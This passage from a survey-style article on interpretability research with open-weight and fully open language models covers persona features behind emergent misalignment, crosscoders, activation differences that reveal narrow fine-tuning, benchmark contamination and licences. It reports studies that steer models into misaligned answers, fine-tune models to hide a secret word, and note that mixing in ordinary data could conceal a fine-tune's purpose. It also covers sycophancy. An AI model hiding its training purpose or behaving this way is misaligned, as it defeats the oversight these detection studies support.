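The same features had also grown stronger, though less so, in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. An increase after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to link a feature to misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this by fine-tuning one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject. They then calculated

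Δᵢ = (average strength of feature i in the harmful copy) − (average strength in the good copy)

so that changes caused by the subject largely cancel out. From the features with the largest changes, they picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested a connection to misalignment, and turned them up one at a time in the well-behaved copies. A language model graded the answers to eight open-ended questions. The table gives the highest percentage of misaligned answers, counting only settings where at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

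| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Best single feature | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

The paper's detailed results do not include the last figure for Qwen, and the highest comparable rate they list is 21.3 per cent. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than steering in Qwen whichever figure is used.

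To check whether steering in any direction would have the same effect, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random features from the same lists of most-changed features. In the three smaller models, steering with the random features produced an average of 0.06 to 0.20 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features. The effect is therefore specific to the selected features, although only a fifth of them caused misalignment.

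These tests show that a feature can produce misaligned answers, but showing that the misaligned copy relies on it requires turning the feature down in that copy. One Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, passed both tests, and turning it down reduced misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. But turning down the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it. Turning up some of the features that harmful training had weakened also made misaligned answers rare. In Llama, turning up a feature for the model's claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent after the medical training.

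### One dictionary for two models

SAEs trained on one version of a model can miss concepts that exist only in another version. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both. For each token, every feature j has a single strength fⱼ but two directions, one per model:

x̂(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + c(base)

x̂(chat) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + c(chat)

If a feature matters only to the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to length zero. Researchers measure this with

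s = ½ · (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

which is 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths and 1 for a feature found only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the usual penalty on feature strengths found 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most of them were also present in the base model. The penalty can make features shared by both models appear to be chat-only.

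One problem is shrinkage, which can make a concept look chat-only when both models represent it. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the crosscoder's penalty reduces each by 0.3. The crosscoder then represents the concept with strength 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. This gives a score s of 1, above the 0.9 cut-off for a chat-only feature, when the correct score is 0.85.

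The other is duplication, where the crosscoder learns two features for a concept that both models share. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues largely fixed both problems by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features per token across a batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't shrink the directions, and a duplicate feature uses up one of the limited places. The chat-only features that remained were easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, and was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request. About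 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that structure a conversation, which supports Goodfire's view that these markers matter for chat behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether the features cause the difference in behaviour. They added the chat version of the features to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. All the features together closed 59 per cent of the gap to the real chat model's predictions over whole responses, and 78 per cent near the start of the response. However, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. The crosscoder therefore captures important differences but misses others that matter about as much.

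A crosscoder also cannot show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when the model uses an existing one.

### Subtracting one model from the other

A simpler method doesn't need a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

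δⱼ = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(original))

at the middle layer. They interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name the words it represents, and they steered the fine-tuned model with it.

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences clearly revealed its subject. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to increase returns. Another Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its words included "cat" and "kitty".

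The study used 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and properties the researchers already knew. The models had been fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give harmful advice, prefer cats or hide a secret word. GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without seeing the training data. It identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models when it had the results from δ and could send the models five prompts, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 prompts but no access to the activations. It got most of the specific details right for 30 per cent of the models with δ and 1 per cent without.

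### Are the test models too easy?

Real fine-tuning may leave much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues found little or none after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and tasks. They suspect that narrow fine-tuning leaves a strong trace because all its training examples share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by always representing that theme.

Replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation along δ with the original model's value made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. The same replacement made Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear.

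Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. When half the data was ordinary text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, although some models also learned the false facts less well. The method is probably good at detecting careless narrow fine-tuning in a downloaded model, but someone who wanted to hide the purpose could make it much harder to find. Its success on the test models is also only weak evidence that it would explain how Meta turned base Llama into an assistant.

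The same caution applies to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, who adapted crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss these changes because the affected features are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction. Kassem and colleagues added a second loss:

L(Δ) = ‖(b − a) − (D(fine-tuned) − D(base)) f‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the two models, and f includes only the 80 per cent of features not reserved for shared concepts. This rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the models. In all ten test models, it found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers steered with them. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outsider would not have, but the researchers report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference. Their test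 models had the same kinds of properties as those of Minder and colleagues, so they may be unusually easy too.

### What a tokenizer shows about its training text

A weight-only release includes the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token. The tokenizer keeps the ordered list of merges because it needs the list to split new text.

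Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this list to estimate how much of the text was in each language or came from code. Each merge implies that the chosen pair was more frequent than every other pair at that point. Suppose "t" followed by "h" appears 20 times per thousand tokens of English and 5 times per thousand tokens of code, while a semicolon followed by a new line appears 0 and 15 times. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, the share of code α must satisfy

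15α ≥ 5α + 20(1 − α)

so at least two thirds of the text was code. Thousands of merges give many such limits, from above and below. Hayase and colleagues used sample texts to count the pairs, then had a computer find the mixture that violates the limits least.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of data. With five languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 for random guessing. For sources such as books, web pages and academic papers, the typical error was about 1.3 points.

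One estimate is that 48 per cent of the text used to train Llama 3's tokenizer was not in English and 30 per cent was code. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, so this estimate uses only the last 27,744, which Meta seems to have added mainly to cover more languages. It does not mean that 48 per cent of Llama 3's pretraining data was in other languages, because a developer can train a tokenizer and a model on different mixtures of text, and the merge list contains information only about the tokenizer's.

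When a tokenizer and a model are trained on different mixtures of text, some tokens may hardly appear in the model's training text. Hayase and colleagues note that these "glitch tokens" can cause very strange behaviour. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about detecting such under-trained tokens automatically. An under-trained token is evidence that the tokenizer's training text contained something rare or missing in the model's, but it doesn't show what the model trained on instead.

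### Finding text that has the same effect

If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the difference contains information about the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients, which show how training on a text would change the weights, to select the texts from a large public collection that best match this difference, and then trains a model on them.

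A model trained on the selected texts sorted AG News articles by topic with 80 per cent accuracy. Training on randomly selected texts gave 65 per cent, and the benchmark for training on suitable data was 88, so the selection closed about two thirds of the gap. The method worked even when the public collection contained none of the real training data. It is therefore useful for imitating a model, but a good result does not show that the developer used the selected texts. Applying the method to pretraining would be much harder because it would need the model's random starting weights, which developers rarely publish.

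Vetter and colleagues also lacked access to the models' training data when they investigated where persona features come from. They instead searched a million web documents from the public training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 for those that activated the features most strongly. Many of the documents they found were about villains, domination or abuse. They do not know whether Llama, Qwen or Gemma trained on any of these documents, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it.

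They could, however, test what the documents do to a finished model. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of the documents did not produce coherent misalignment. After Gemma 3 27B was fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same documents, up to 10.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0 per cent when the questions and answers were based on random documents. The subject of the documents therefore contributes to the effect, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text.

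### Did Qwen2.5 see the test questions?

A model's output can sometimes be evidence of what was in its training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of mathematics problems and let them continue. One problem was to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40 per cent of this problem, Qwen2.5 7B wrote the rest word for word and solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

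The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60 per cent.

| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math completed 273 problems (54.6 per cent) and Llama 19 (3.8 per cent). Completing a problem exactly is difficult without having seen it. If 15 tokens are missing and a model has an 80 per cent chance of guessing each one correctly, it gets them all right about 3.5 per cent of the time, close to Llama's rate. To match Qwen2.5-Math's rate, it would need a chance of about 96 per cent on each token.

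Qwen2.5-Math completed none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which were published after its release. If it were simply much better than Llama at predicting how mathematics problems are worded, it should have completed some of them. A score of zero out of 100 on LiveMathBench would be unlikely if its true rate there were above about 3 per cent. LiveMathBench may be harder to complete for other reasons, since Llama's rate also fell to zero, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points.

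The test is therefore strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had trained on many MATH-500 problems. It does not show where the text came from, how often it appeared, or whether it was in the general pretraining data or the extra mathematics data that Alibaba used for the Math version. The higher rate for the Math version suggests that the extra training contributed. A low rate could mean that a benchmark was absent from the training data or that its problems appeared too rarely for the model to repeat them, so the low scores on Minerva Math don't establish that it was absent.

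Wu and colleagues used this result to explain other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama. They argue that the training helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math on generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made them worse.

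This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are all long calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its initial score.

Memorisation could also affect interpretability studies. When Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500, some of its improvement could have come from recalling solutions rather than reasoning. Wu and colleagues' completion test covered 7B models, so it does not show how much of MATH-500 the 32B model had memorised. Repeating the steering experiment on problems published after Qwen2.5's release would separate the two explanations.

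## What does the absence of training data and checkpoints rule out?

Each training step overwrites the previous weights, so a published model contains only the final ones. Alibaba used 26 intermediate checkpoints to rank benchmarks, but outsiders can't download any of them. Without checkpoints and training text, researchers have trouble determining when a mechanism formed, which documents produced it, and whether the model memorized an answer or computed it. They also cannot be sure whether an SAE's features come from the text used to train the model or the text used to train the SAE.

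### When did a mechanism form?

Checkpoints let researchers repeat an experiment on the same model at earlier stages of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) did this with the fully open Pythia 1B, testing whether it prefers the right verb form after a noun, such as "the students write" over "the students writes". The model performed near chance after 128 million tokens of training. After 4 billion it was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and it stayed at that level until training ended at 286 billion.

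To see what changed inside, they trained a crosscoder (one dictionary for several models) with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three checkpoints. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much switching the feature off would favour the wrong verb form. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

share(c) = |effect(c)| / Σ|effect|

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
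|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man", usually the noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The early model relied more on word fragments, and broader classes of noun became important later. From the finished weights alone, a researcher could find the feature for plural people but could not tell that it had mattered more at 4 billion tokens. Some features that seem to appear late in training may have formed earlier, because Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on feature strengths that Minder and colleagues found could make shared features look exclusive to one model.

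Mechanisms can also lose importance during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B on the name-completion task that researchers had traced in GPT-2. The circuit's necessity, meaning how much the model depends on it for the task, was 50 to 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, then fell to between 9 and 13 per cent in a short final stage. Anyone who had only the finished model would see the low figure and could easily conclude that the circuit had never mattered much.

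Without checkpoints, a researcher can still compare a model's base and instruct versions, but these show only two points in its training. Researchers could also assume that Llama developed in the same way as some fully open model, but this is risky because the timing can differ even between two sizes of the same model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B and 7B both already copied repeated labels in a prompt at the first checkpoint tested, and learned not to copy when no label was repeated. The 7B model mostly avoided copying in that case by 42 billion tokens, while the 1B model began to do so somewhere between 315 and 839 billion. Only the 7B model then learned to pick the label for the correct class.

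Timing differs even more between model families. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training paths for the tendency to give in to a user. They wrote a verdict as the model's own answer, such as that it was wrong to give peanut cookies to an allergic friend. They then measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

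When Ai2 added text with instructions to Olmo 3 7B's training mix, the difference jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. In the first version of Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, and in K2 Horizon 3.7B it was present from the first checkpoint tested. These results give no basis for guessing when the difference appeared in Llama or Qwen. The instructions may not have caused the jump in Olmo 3, since the new training mix also contained more code and mathematics. Testing this would take a second training run without the instructions, which Ai2's data and code make possible.

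### Which documents caused a behaviour?

The surest way to find out whether a document caused a behaviour is to train the model again without it, but nobody can afford to do this for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In the version that Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use to study a model's internal parts, the estimate is

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

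Here z is a training document, L(z) is the model's loss on it, and −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The number f measures the behaviour, and moving the weights a small step along ∇f increases it. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

Ignoring H, the influence is the dot product of the two directions. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of f is (2, −1). A document that pushes the weights by (3, 1) has an influence of 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so it strengthens the behaviour. A document that pushes them by (−1, 2) has an influence of −4, so it weakens the behaviour.

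The formula can score only documents that the researcher has. Anyone can score a public web page against Llama, but Meta may not have trained on that page, so the score estimates only what effect training on it would have. Calculating H properly also requires the training text.

Chen, Luo and Pan studied induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". The researchers took four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored the documents each was trained on while these heads were forming. They then repeated that stretch of training with the same settings and data order, either leaving out the highest-scoring documents (at most 10 per cent of the total) or using them more often.

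Removing the highest-scoring documents made the heads form later or more weakly, and adding extra copies made them form sooner. Changing the same number of random documents had almost no effect, which is causal evidence that the scores identify text that affects how the heads form. The highest-scoring documents were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

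Chen and colleagues also found that the heads reached about the same final strength however the data was changed. The heads' score rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the training samples. The high-scoring documents therefore mainly affected how fast the heads formed, and no small set of documents was responsible for them. A rarer behaviour, such as a false belief about one person, might depend on a few pages.

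Even with the training text, such evidence takes a lot of compute to produce. Chen and colleagues ranked the documents for OLMo 2 1B and 7B but did not have the compute to retrain the models. Retraining to check the estimates in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic test of influence functions on the pretraining of language models. It separates the documents that contain some property from the rest of the text, so the right answer is known in advance. Until such tests have covered larger models, a high influence score is better treated as a reason to investigate a document than as proof that it affected the model.

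The order of the training documents matters too. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that text a model sees later in training has more influence on the result. A document's average effect over many shuffled training runs can therefore differ from its effect in the run that produced the published model, and studies often confuse the two. Measuring the effect in that particular run requires the exact order of the documents as well as their text.

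For models released only as weights, researchers have searched another model's training text for suspicious documents or picked public texts that would have a similar effect. Neither method can identify the documents the developer trained on.

### Did the model remember the answer or work it out?

If a model correctly answers a mathematics problem that was not in its training text, it worked out the answer or guessed it. If the problem was in the training text, the model may have recalled the answer or solved the problem anyway. The answer reads the same in each case, so nobody can classify it without knowing what the model was trained on. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls unknown overlap between training and test data a "substantial confound" even for models with public weights.

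Exact completions can reveal some memorised problems, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500, but a failed completion is little evidence that a problem was absent from the training data. Statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data are also weak. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study that ran such tests on Pythia, whose public training text let the researchers check the results. The tests barely beat random guessing, partly because the training set is huge and the model sees most of it about once, so an ordinary document leaves hardly any trace.

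When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for problems they plan to use in later training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* before training versions of their base model with reinforcement learning alone. They removed problems from the new training set that overlapped with the base model's training text, so gains from the new training are less likely to be recalled answers. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen, because its training data isn't public. The search may miss reworded or translated problems.

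Some tests can partly make up for the missing training text. Problems published after a model's release show what it can do with new material, but they don't show how it answered older problems. For simple tasks, researchers can change an intermediate step in the model's computation. In Gemma 2 2B, swapping Texas features for California ones showed that the model used the state to find the capital, whatever its training data contained about Dallas.

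A third approach is to write prompts on which a superficial pattern and the real task lead to different answers. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models three solved arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

Anyone with the weights can run this test, but the result can depend on when the developer stopped training. Olmo 3 32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1 per cent to its training text, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. The swing is partly due to the scoring, which counts only which of two answers is more probable, but Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in the probabilities themselves.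 They suggest that the most recent text determines whether the model uses the shallow method or the general one. Without intermediate checkpoints, users of a published model cannot check whether it would have scored differently slightly earlier or later in training.

### Do features come from the model's data or the dictionary's?

Outside researchers trained SAEs for Llama on SlimPajama and chat logs in place of Meta's pretraining text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used proprietary text for the SAEs that the Llama Scope paper lists for comparison. An SAE learns features for whatever often appears in its training text, so Llama Scope may have no feature for a concept that Llama represents but that is rare in SlimPajama. Conversely, some of its features may exist because of SlimPajama's mixture of code, papers and web pages.

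Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid outside text by training each SAE on text the model generated from only its beginning-of-text marker. The idea is that this text resembles the model's training data. As Paulo and Belrose had done, they measured how many features two SAEs with different random starting points share, on the assumption that unsuitable text makes the features less stable.

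| Model | Own text | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.71 | 0.61 to 0.71 (instruction data) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.22 (instruction data) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.22 (The Pile and FineWeb) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 (The Pile), 0.094 (FineWeb) |

The Pythia models are base models that were not trained on instruction data, and SAEs trained on such data were less stable, clearly so for the 2.8B model. SAEs for the 2.8B model also did worse when trained on text written by the 1.4B model than on the 2.8B model's own text (0.23 against 0.29), although both models had learned from the same corpus. But for both Llama models in the table, ordinary web text did better than the model's own text. Across all five models compared, the model's own text scored below The Pile every time and below FineWeb in four cases.

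The researchers suggest that web collections are varied enough to cover what these models know. That is mildly reassuring for Llama Scope, since SlimPajama is also a broad collection. The researchers' other measure counts "fake" features, which are often active on random strings of tokens. These were less common with the model's own text in five of seven models.

For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the random starting point affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns much more than the choice of text does. Cho and colleagues trained on 150 million tokens, and only about a tenth of the features had a match in a second run on the same text. Paulo and Belrose found 30 per cent for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, but they used far more text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features become more reproducible with more data, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much,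 so the smaller amount of text may explain part of Cho and colleagues' low figure.

Random initialization complicates any claim that a feature comes from the text an SAE was trained on. If one SAE trained on chats and another trained on web pages share 25 per cent of their features, most of the difference could come from their initializations. Finding the same feature in repeated training runs is also only indirect evidence that it is relevant, because an SAE could learn the same irrelevant feature twice.

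To test directly whether the choice of training text matters, one could train several SAEs on a fully open model, some on its actual corpus and some on a stand-in such as SlimPajama, and check whether SAEs trained on different texts differ more than SAEs trained on the same text. Cho and colleagues did not make this comparison. Pythia would suit it because it was trained on The Pile, but their stability tests with The Pile used other models.

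### Are weight-only models unfit for science?

Biderman and colleagues accept that knowing why a model gave a certain answer to a certain input is useful, for example to a company that sells the model. But they consider it "fundamentally limited" as science, which they think should ask why the model developed the behaviour. Unlike a description of one set of weights, which may apply to nothing else, an account of the training process could apply to every model it produces.

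For example, neurons that respond to a single class of output once looked like a promising way to interpret a network. Later work found that they harm performance, and a study of training explained them as remnants of an early stage. On this view, someone who studies only finished models risks mistaking such remnants for parts the network needs.

Wen and colleagues repeated the emergent misalignment experiment starting from many Olmo 3 checkpoints. Training on the same insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. Studies of emergent misalignment in Llama or Qwen typically start from one published version of each model, so their findings may depend partly on where the developer stopped training.

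Many questions are about the finished model. A hospital that runs Llama needs to know how its copy behaves and what would change the model's answers, and it can find out by experiment. Similarly, the findings about the boundary check in Alpaca and the helix that Llama uses for numbers would not change if Meta published its training data. Michaelov and colleagues similarly rate public weights as enough for evaluating and comparing models and "sometimes" enough for studying mechanisms, but they consider training data and checkpoints necessary for questions about training.

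A toy model has one weight, which starts at 0, and it shows some behaviour if the weight is at least 2. In one training history, document A adds 3 to the weight and document B then subtracts 1. In another, documents C and D each add 1. Both histories end with a weight of 2, so the final models are identical, and no probe, steering test or SAE can show which documents produced the behaviour.

| | First history | Second history |
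|---|---|---|
| Documents in order | A (+3), B (−1) | C (+1), D (+1) |
| Final weight | 2 | 2 |
| Shows the behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Weight without the last document | 3 | 1 |
| Shows the behaviour without it | Yes | No |

If two training histories produce the same final weights, the model shows the same behaviour in both cases, and the same interventions stop it. But whether the model would show that behaviour if the developer had dropped the last training document can depend on the history, and no experiment on the final weights can settle that question.

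Models with different training histories rarely end up with identical weights, but they can look alike on average. Huang and Cai compared models that developers had trained further from the same base in different ways. Such models may give in to users about equally often, but on different questions. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error in predicting which questions it gives in on, compared with 19 per cent for a sibling from the same base. Researchers can find out where each model gives in from the finished models alone, but they need the intermediate checkpoints to explain why the models differ.

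The strong claim therefore fails as a general rule, though it holds for explanations of how a behaviour arose. It is also a fair warning against generalising from one set of weights to language models as a whole. Fully open releases don't remove that problem by themselves. Biderman and colleagues also want to know which findings survive a change of random seed, and a single published training run can't show that, however well documented.

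### What a fully open model offers, and what it costs

The table compares Olmo 3 with the weight-only models that interpretability researchers use most.

| | Olmo 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Yes | Yes | Not for the 32B model | Yes |
| Checkpoints from pretraining | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model after each later training stage | Yes | No | No | No |
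| Pretraining text | Yes, about 6 trillion tokens | No | No | No |
| Data for instruction and reasoning training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Full training code and logs | Yes | No | No | No |

Ai2 also publishes the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it chose the pretraining text, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for groups with less computing power.

Ettinger and colleagues compared the reasoning version of their 32B model with weight-only models of the same size in December 2025. Scores are percentages.

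| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 96.2 | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 69.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |

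Olmo beat Qwen3 on seven of the 16 tests and the distilled model on 11. Ai2, Olmo's developer, reported the scores itself, but they include Olmo's clear losses in science, logic and programming. Ai2 trained Olmo on about a sixth as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3, which may explain some of the gap.

At this size, a researcher gives up little performance by choosing the fully open model. The same seems to be true of smaller models. According to its developer's *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Instella-MoE, a fully open model with 2.8 billion active parameters, matches or beats weight-only models with a similar number.

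The comparison is dated, because Alibaba has released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 since Qwen3. The lack of training data and checkpoints is also a bigger obstacle to studying the largest models. Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 4 are more than twice as large as the biggest K2 Horizon model. A researcher who wants to know how a trillion-parameter model acquired some ability has to study a smaller model and hope that the answer also applies to the larger one.

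## How do licences, missing versions and the pace of releases affect the research?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model accepts its licence. The licence makes little difference to private experiments, but it matters when a researcher publishes something built from the model, such as a fine-tuned copy or an SAE.

| Model | Licence | Main duties when publishing a modified copy |
|---|---|---|
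| Llama 3.3 | Meta's own | Include the licence and a notice, display "Built with Llama", start the new model's name with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Include Google's terms and bind users to its list of prohibited uses |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Include the licence and mark changed files |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4 Flash | MIT | Include the licence |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Include the licence and mark changed files |

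Meta's use policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 do not grant people who live in the European Union, or companies based there, the rights to the models that process images. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 handle only text, so researchers there can use them.

### Does an SAE have to be called "Llama"?

Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires a published AI model's name to begin with "Llama" if someone made or improved the model with Llama "or any outputs or results of the Llama Materials". Taken literally, this rule covers a published Qwen3 model that a researcher fine-tuned on text generated by Llama 3.3, although it contains none of Llama's weights. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* have the same clause.

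Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, apart from versions of Llama 2 itself. Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1.

None of these clauses mentions SAEs. An SAE is a network trained on a model's activations, which could well count as "results" of the model, so the cautious choice is to follow the naming rule. Goodfire does so with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50, and its model card requires users to accept the Llama 3.3 licence. The name of EleutherAI's sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x begins with "sae" instead. The Fudan team published Llama Scope under Apache 2.0, but that licence covers only the SAEs. Applying them to new text requires Llama's activations, and therefore Meta's licence as well.

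Activation oracles and the verbalisers in natural language autoencoders are a clearer case, because they are retrained copies of the model under study. Neuronpedia named its verbaliser Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av-FP8. An SAE, however, can be published without any part of the model. *REINS-SAE*, a set of dictionaries for small Qwen3.5 models, contains only the SAE weights, so users get the models from Alibaba.

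DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which many of the reasoning studies used, shows how more than one licence can apply to a model. DeepSeek offers it under the MIT licence but made it from Llama 3.1 8B, so Meta's terms apply too, including the requirement that the model's name begin with "Llama", which it does not. These terms have probably hindered interpretability researchers little so far. Missing versions of the models have been a bigger obstacle.

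### Models without a base version

Meta released Llama 3.3 70B only as an instruct model, so researchers cannot check which of its behaviours came from pretraining. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B is the obvious stand-in. Both models have 80 layers and activations of the same length, so a researcher can compare them token by token. But a difference between them could come from the instruction training or from anything else Meta changed between the two releases.

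Comparing the weights of Llama 3.3 with those of the Llama 3.1 base model would take little compute and show how good a stand-in the base model is. Separately pretrained models have unrelated weights even if their architecture is identical, while fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If the cosine similarities between the two models' weight matrices are close to 1, Llama 3.3 almost certainly descends from that base model.

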